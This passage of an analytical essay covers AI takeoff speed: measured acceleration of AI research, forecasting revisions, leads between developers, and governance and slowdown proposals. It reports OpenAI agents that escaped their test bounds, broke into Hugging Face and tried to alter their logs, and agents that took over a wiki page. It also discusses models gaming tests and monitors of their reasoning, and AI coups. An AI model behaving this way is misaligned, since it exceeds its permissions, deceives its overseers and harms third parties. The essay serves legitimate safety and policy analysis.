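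If an agent succeeds about half the time at tasks of two to four hours, its horizon on OpenAI's own work is roughly three hours, about a ninth of the 27 hours that METR measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80 percent success, where horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap was expected, since METR had already found that agents do worse on messy tasks. But Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on METR's trend. Part of the widening could come from researchers giving agents harder work as they improve, which would hold down the success rate even at a fixed task length.

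Producing more code, running more experiments or finishing more tasks does not necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. AI may help a team test many more ideas without improving them. OpenAI also expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had much more computing power than a year earlier.

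### Progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. METR found that AI capabilities at the company had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

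The results for public models alone fit a less dramatic reading that Mowshowitz describes, in which capabilities jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise improved at the same rate as before. The results for unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more likely. Outsiders can't check most of the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

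Doubling the overall pace takes much more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

1. Better software supplies only part of the growth in effective compute. If it normally supplies half, and the growth in physical computing doesn't change, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. If it supplies two thirds, software must improve 2.5 times as fast.
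2. Software research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in software is the square root of the increase in labour. A two- to threefold speed-up then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the increase in labour must keep growing just to hold the new pace.

Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies research labour at Anthropic about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a multiplier of about 12, but this is weak support for the guess because people judge their own speed-up badly. METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey of model use gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

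If these figures are roughly right, extra labour has evidently sped up research even though the growth of computing power hasn't accelerated, which helps with the dispute over chips for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks but leaves open a shortage that starts to matter later. The CES formula from the last section supports his view. With half the weight on each input, 12 times as much labour speeds up software about 3.5-fold if ρ is 0, threefold if ρ is −0.2 and 2.6-fold if ρ is −0.4. Nobody can tell these cases apart with present data, and their speedups diverge widely only with far more labour.

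Davidson concluded from METR's findings that full automation of AI research is much closer than he had thought. He changed his mind only moderately about whether progress would then keep accelerating, and wrote that it "still could go either way".

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden's 2025 paper, starts at the point when a company can use AI to replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. That multiplies research labour by 900. The stock of chips then stays fixed while AI improves the software.

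The simulation draws its three main inputs at random from ranges the authors chose: how much software progress speeds up at the start (2-fold to 32-fold), the initial returns to research effort, *r*, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits (6 to 16 orders of magnitude). Each doubling of software lowers *r* by a fixed amount, so that *r* reaches zero at the limit and progress stops. With an initial *r* of 1.2, their median, *r* drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. If the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, this happens after five or six doublings.

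| Progress at the recent pace | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

These years measure total AI progress, from both chips and software. The authors credit software with half of recent progress, so fitting three years of total progress into one requires six years' worth of software progress.

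Davidson and Houlden warn of "garbage in, garbage out", and a simple check shows that their headline numbers mostly reflect their guess about the initial speed-up in software progress. Suppose software progress speeds up at the start and then stays at that pace for a year, with no feedback and no limits. Three years of progress then requires an initial speed-up of at least 6-fold, and ten years requires at least 20-fold. In the range they chose, which gives equal weight to each doubling between 2 and 32, the chances of these are 60 percent and 17 percent, almost exactly the same as in the full simulation. The match is partly luck, because feedback and limits push the result in opposite directions.

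That guess rests on thin evidence. It draws partly on a survey of five researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold, with a typical value of 5. When the survey asked them to estimate the separate sources of the speed-up, the typical total was 14, nearly three times as high. The distance to the limits is even more uncertain, and the authors say that estimating it involves a fair amount of guesswork.

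### AI 2027 and its revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed story, *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year when they published it, but their median dates were somewhat later. They have since revised their forecasts several times.

| Date | Assessment or forecast |
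|---|---|
| February 2026 | Measured progress is at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Little change; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down |

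Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made the first assessment in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent of the scenario's. Yet in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's findings, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can be behind in the first assessment and ahead in the second because the first covers measures such as benchmark scores, while the second covers how much AI speeds up AI research. A takeoff driven by AI research depends more on that speedup, but it is much harder to measure, and this estimate of it comes from one heavily redacted report about one company.

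Personal judgement also moved these dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that Kokotajlo had assumed AI would need an 80 percent time horizon of three years to replace programmers, but cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, since it was unclear whether any finite horizon would mean AI could replace them.

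Most of the revisions concern when takeoff will start rather than how long it will last. Naam's comparison counts against the scenario's account of practical abilities, because the scenario implies time horizons at 80 percent success that are more than 100 times those inside OpenAI and Google.

### The scenarios that now look less likely

The evidence up to December 2026 is strongest against a takeoff in which AI contributes little to research until it can do all of it. AI already does much of the research work while people choose the direction. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's newest model before release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The claim that extra research labour is useless without extra chips is also hard to defend. A takeoff lasting many decades looks less likely too, because it would require a sharp slowdown that none of these measures shows,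 though work that depends on judgement could still lag for years.

The data are consistent with Yudkowsky's expectation of ordinary progress followed by a sudden end. They also can't yet distinguish a lasting one-time speed-up from one that compounds. Takeoff could take several years if the speed-up happens only once, but perhaps much less than a year if it compounds. Time horizons fit a one-time speed-up slightly better, while the findings at Anthropic make compounding more plausible.

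To tell how far hardware sets the pace, researchers need to know how much faster software improves when AI labour grows but computing power doesn't. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), comes closest to a controlled test of AI's help. It randomly assigned people either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the pilot covered only one task, which had an obvious score, and making a script faster is very different from making a better AI model.

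A more useful version would give teams the same chips and different generations of AI, let them work for months on open-ended research, and judge the results by how much they improved a real training run. If each generation produced a larger improvement in the same time, even though the easier discoveries had already been made, that would be strong evidence of compounding. Companies could also regularly publish the scores of their unreleased models, along with the computing power behind them. Anthropic evidently has such data, and METR has seen some of it.

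## How takeoff speed changes the risks

A takeoff that lasts several years rather than a few months gives people more time to correct dangerous systems, catch up with the leading developer or build defences. How much safer this makes them depends on how they use the time, since they could also spend all of it in an arms race.

### Time to learn from failures

Engineers usually make a technology safe by seeing how it fails and fixing the cause. Suppose that investigating a serious AI failure, finding a remedy and building it into the next system takes six months. A three-year takeoff leaves time to do this six times, while a three-month takeoff ends before the first remedy is ready. If AI were advancing ten times as fast as today, it would also make five years' worth of progress at today's pace during those six months, so the remedy would have to work on systems far more advanced than the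 one that failed.

An incident in the summer of 2026 gave the kind of warning that people hope a slow takeoff would provide. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its latest models. The incident also taught researchers something about how training carries over to new situations. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), notes that the agents kept to a rule against tricking people but broke the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

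Such warnings help only if people hear about them. Another group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki page, and according to Kahn, the company didn't disclose the incident.

A harder problem is that some failures may appear only in systems strong enough to hide or exploit them. Once an AI can tell a test from real use, it might pass every test and save its bad behaviour for real use, in which case people would learn nothing from years of apparently good behaviour. OpenAI's main safeguard against this is to read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Pachocki says this safeguard is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing any.

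People can't learn everything from weaker systems, but skill at deception probably develops gradually. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to alter their records, and investigators found out. In a slow takeoff, people are more likely to see clumsy attempts like this before they face a system that succeeds. In a fast takeoff, the clumsy stage might last only a few weeks.

### Leads and the balance of power

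A fast takeoff widens the technical gap between a leading developer and its rivals. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues estimate, the leader's software is about 2.5 times as efficient as its rival's. If progress were ten times faster, those six months would bring five years of progress at today's pace, and the leader's software would be about 10,000 times as efficient.

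The lead would take a while to reach that size. The table shows two developers under Chan and colleagues' calculation, in which progress speeds up to ten times today's pace over 17 months. The leader stays at that pace after month 17, and the follower repeats the leader's progress exactly six months later.

| Months since the leader automated its research | Lead, measured in progress at today's pace | Leader's advantage in software efficiency |
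|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 2.5-fold |
| 12 | 10 months | 5-fold |
| 17 | 2 years | about 40-fold |
| 23 | 5 years | about 10,000-fold |

Software that is 10,000 times as efficient wouldn't make an army 10,000 times as strong, but a large enough lead could still give one actor what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages that would let it dominate the world. The actor might never use this ability. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online discussion of the idea, in which one commenter suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Another doubted that the few bombs of 1945 would have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union.

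According to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought the leading project might get a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast", because progress would speed up once AI was driving its own improvement. In the same online discussion, Christiano agreed that a very fast change in ability would produce such an advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still produce only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs.

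Today's leading developers start from a larger base than the team in that example. Anthropic has recently been spending about $40 billion a year on computing, so a 2,500-fold gain in productivity would match a world economy of $100 trillion.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could pull ahead even if AI progress resembled the industrial revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He started from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that a great power thirty years ahead of all the others could have taken over the world at several points in the past 300 years. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough. A company could build up such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret, since he didn't expect leaks and spying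 to speed up as much as research. He put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more. (He also equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but at 10 to 100 times the pace it would be 5 to 50.)

He later found a mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret discoveries and its rival gains 60 a year, so the rival needs six months to catch up. If progress becomes ten times as fast for everyone, the rival gains 600 a year and needs only 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader must now have 300 secret discoveries. It can do this if it makes nearly all of its progress alone, as both developers in the table do. If most of its progress comes from published research that its rivals can also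 use, its lead in time shrinks as everyone speeds up.

Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. It wouldn't have to defeat a government in war, because it might take one over through lobbying and persuasion. (He usually imagined that AI had already taken over the company.)

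Imitation is the main check on a leader's advantage. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best open models, which anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones, so a lasting monopoly is unlikely at today's pace. But rivals learn from the models a leader sells, the papers it publishes and the staff it loses, and they would have much less to copy if it kept its best systems for its own research. And if progress were ten times faster, a four-month gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

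### Defences that AI speeds up less than threats

Some defences depend on factories, laws and public consent, which AI can't speed up as much as it speeds up thinking. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could help design either, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous virus takes 24 months to design and one month to produce, while a vaccine takes 12 months to design and 24 to make and deliver. If both projects start together, the vaccine arrives 11 months after the virus. If AI makes design ten times as fast for both projects but production and delivery take as long as before, the virus is ready after about three months and the vaccine after about 25. The time people go unprotected roughly doubles, to nearly 22 months.

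In computer security, attackers and defenders are more evenly matched, because AI can both find a weakness and write the repair. But organisations take time to approve and install repairs. Pachocki thinks defenders have a narrow window to use the best available models to secure critical systems.

Lawmaking may be even slower. If AI advances at ten times today's pace, a law that takes two years to pass will take effect after what would now be 20 years of AI progress. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people would have no time for long deliberation or trial and error, even on questions as large as the rights of digital beings. Davidson, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at around 50 percent and criticizes political institutions for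 having no serious strategy for one.

But many threats need factories too. An AI that designs a new missile still has to get somebody to build it. The mismatch between threats and defences is worst for threats that copy themselves, such as viruses and malicious software. People can also build some defences in advance, for instance by stockpiling medical supplies and writing emergency plans. If they did this well, the speed of takeoff would matter less, but they would have to start before they knew which threats were real.

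### Dangers of a slow takeoff

In a slow takeoff, the world spends longer in a period when AI is dangerous but can't yet solve the problems it creates. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists what might happen when AI is close to human level: more people could make biological weapons, armies could use vast swarms of drones, political life could break down, and the rising stakes could lead to a major war. If the chance of a catastrophe in this period were 2 percent a year, it would add up to about 4 percent over two years and 18 percent over ten.

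A slow takeoff would also give more actors dangerous systems. If open models stay four months behind the best closed ones, a three-month takeoff would end before any open model matched the AI that began it. In a five-year takeoff, anyone with enough chips could run human-level AI for more than four and a half years before superintelligence arrived. This wider access would make it harder for one group to dominate, but whether it is safer overall depends on how well defence keeps up with attack.

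A long race gives rivals more chances to reach an agreement, but it also keeps them under pressure to cut corners. Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses on AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. But he doesn't think researchers as a group should greatly accelerate this research, especially in the short term. Every developer can reason this way for as long as the race lasts.

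People could also lose influence without any single event alarming them enough to stop. As AI does more of the research, fewer people have the chance or expertise to spot its mistakes. Chan and colleagues point out that with automation in government, a would-be dictator would need fewer people's cooperation. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. A slow takeoff gives such changes more time to become hard to reverse. In a fast one, people might hand over the same decisions sooner because they couldn't keep up.

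The gradual part could also end abruptly. In his review, Kokotajlo says the disaster he finds most plausible is something like a coup, in which many powerful AI systems join together against people.

### The case for going faster

Delay has costs as well. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. They would have about 1,400 if medicine kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching superintelligence immediately then raises average life expectancy as long as

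(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 percent.

This compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait. On the same figures, about one person in 40 would die during a one-year wait for superintelligence. If launching today carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, the wait is worthwhile as long as it brings the risk below 18 percent. So even on Bostrom's terms, a 20 percent risk justifies launching now only if another year of safety work would reduce it very little.

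Bostrom's calculation also leaves out future generations. If they count, extinction is a far greater loss, and even a small reduction in risk can justify a very long delay, as Bostrom himself argued in 2003. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is often to move quickly until AI is ready, then pause before using it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers have the real system to study, and to slow down after a year or so. The best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. If this is right, a slow takeoff is less valuable than a well-timed stop near the end, though that is also when the leader would gain most from continuing.

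AI could speed up safety research too. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already found better solutions to one safety problem than human experts did. Pachocki points out that general progress has often made safety methods possible. For example, developers couldn't read a model's reasoning until models reasoned in writing. If AI sped up safety research as much as everything else, a fast takeoff would include as much safety work as a slow one.

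That seems optimistic. Pachocki also says that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. It is much easier to measure whether a model has improved at programming than whether it would behave well in situations that appear unmonitored. Safety research would therefore probably speed up less than other AI research, unless developers gave it more of their computing power.

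### Rules for hardware and rules for research

Most proposals for governing AI focus on hardware, according to Forethought. They include tracking chips and requiring safety tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Rules that restrict chips or set compute thresholds work best if hardware sets the pace. A government can then slow the development of the most capable systems by restricting chips, and it can see new factories and data centres coming years ahead. If software sets the pace, a fixed threshold soon misses dangerous models. For example, if algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in a year and 10²³ in two. Regulators could keep up by lowering the threshold tenfold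 every year, but if software progress became ten times as fast, they would have to lower it tenfold about every five weeks.

Forethought concludes that regulators would need to monitor companies' research and test the most powerful systems they use internally. Hardware rules would still have some effect, since automated researchers need chips to run on and may need many more for experiments. Pachocki says progress in algorithms tends to correlate with access to computing power. If he is right, limiting the chips available for research would slow software progress too. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments and data-centre operators develop ways to pause particular research workloads. This could work even in a takeoff driven by software, though inspectors would have to tell automated research apart from customers' ordinary work.

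Governments can't do much of this without knowing how far companies have automated their research. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't cover this use adequately or don't specify what companies must measure. They propose that companies report the share of research that AI does, the pace of efficiency gains, any incidents involving internal systems, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest placing outside auditors at some companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants.

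Sarma and colleagues explain that companies are unlikely to share such figures individually, because any company that did so alone would worry about its competitors, regulators and reputation. They also suggest that governments reconsider their plans if AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. Whether AI has passed that threshold depends on how one measures automation. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80 percent of approved code by May 2026, but in August it did only 26 percent of research and development work with just high-level supervision.

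Governments could also limit the pace of AI progress. Chan and colleagues suggest considering limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. In Forethought's version, companies would commit not to let AI push software progress past a threshold, such as five times its recent pace, without special precautions. These would include strong security, safeguards against AI that sabotages its successors, and outside approval for the most important decisions. A limit would also keep leads smaller. If progress is five times as fast as today, a six-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at today's pace, compared with five years if it is ten times as fast.

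The pace is hard to measure. Epoch AI's estimates of software progress range from 1 to 5.6 doublings a year, so the uncertainty about today's pace is as large as the speed-up that Forethought's example would forbid. A company could measure it better by running the same tests on its own systems every month, because a constant error wouldn't affect the comparison. But it could also choose tests that made progress look slow, so outsiders would have to check. Chan and colleagues add that a government could abuse badly designed limits to slow down every company except its favourite.

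### The call for a slowdown

On 6 September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". By alignment he means getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, and he wanted outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI had already called for an international organisation that could slow development when necessary, shortly after Anthropic made a similar statement.

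Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was blunter two days later. According to Axios, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence.

Pachocki thinks the best argument against his proposal to slow down is that people will need much smarter AI to defend themselves against other AI. Kahn calls this circular because it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. It isn't quite circular, because defenders could use a strong system to secure the world's software without then building a stronger one. But they would have to trust that system, and Pachocki wants to slow down because developers can't yet be confident enough in their systems.

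Some critics doubt that the companies are sincere. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Those efforts are a good reason not to rely on voluntary slowdowns, but they aren't evidence about whether Pachocki is right about the risks.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", which is a serious objection to pausing alone. A developer with a four-month lead can spend up to four months on extra safety work and still be first. If leads, measured in time, shrink as everyone speeds up, as Kokotajlo came to believe, that margin could fall to a few weeks when developers most need it.

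Bessent's objection is weaker against an agreement that both countries could check. *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, proposes one. Lawfare describes it as a plan to delay superintelligence in which the United States and China are extremely open about their AI research. Hardware would be easier to check than software, because a data centre is much harder to hide than a new training method. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research on verification before they need it.

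Any pause would also have to cover the right activities. If it stopped training while companies kept buying chips, it would add to the hardware overhang. If it stopped hardware growth but not software research, AI could keep improving on existing chips. Bostrom, who favours a short pause near the end of AI development, warns that a badly run one could do more harm than good.
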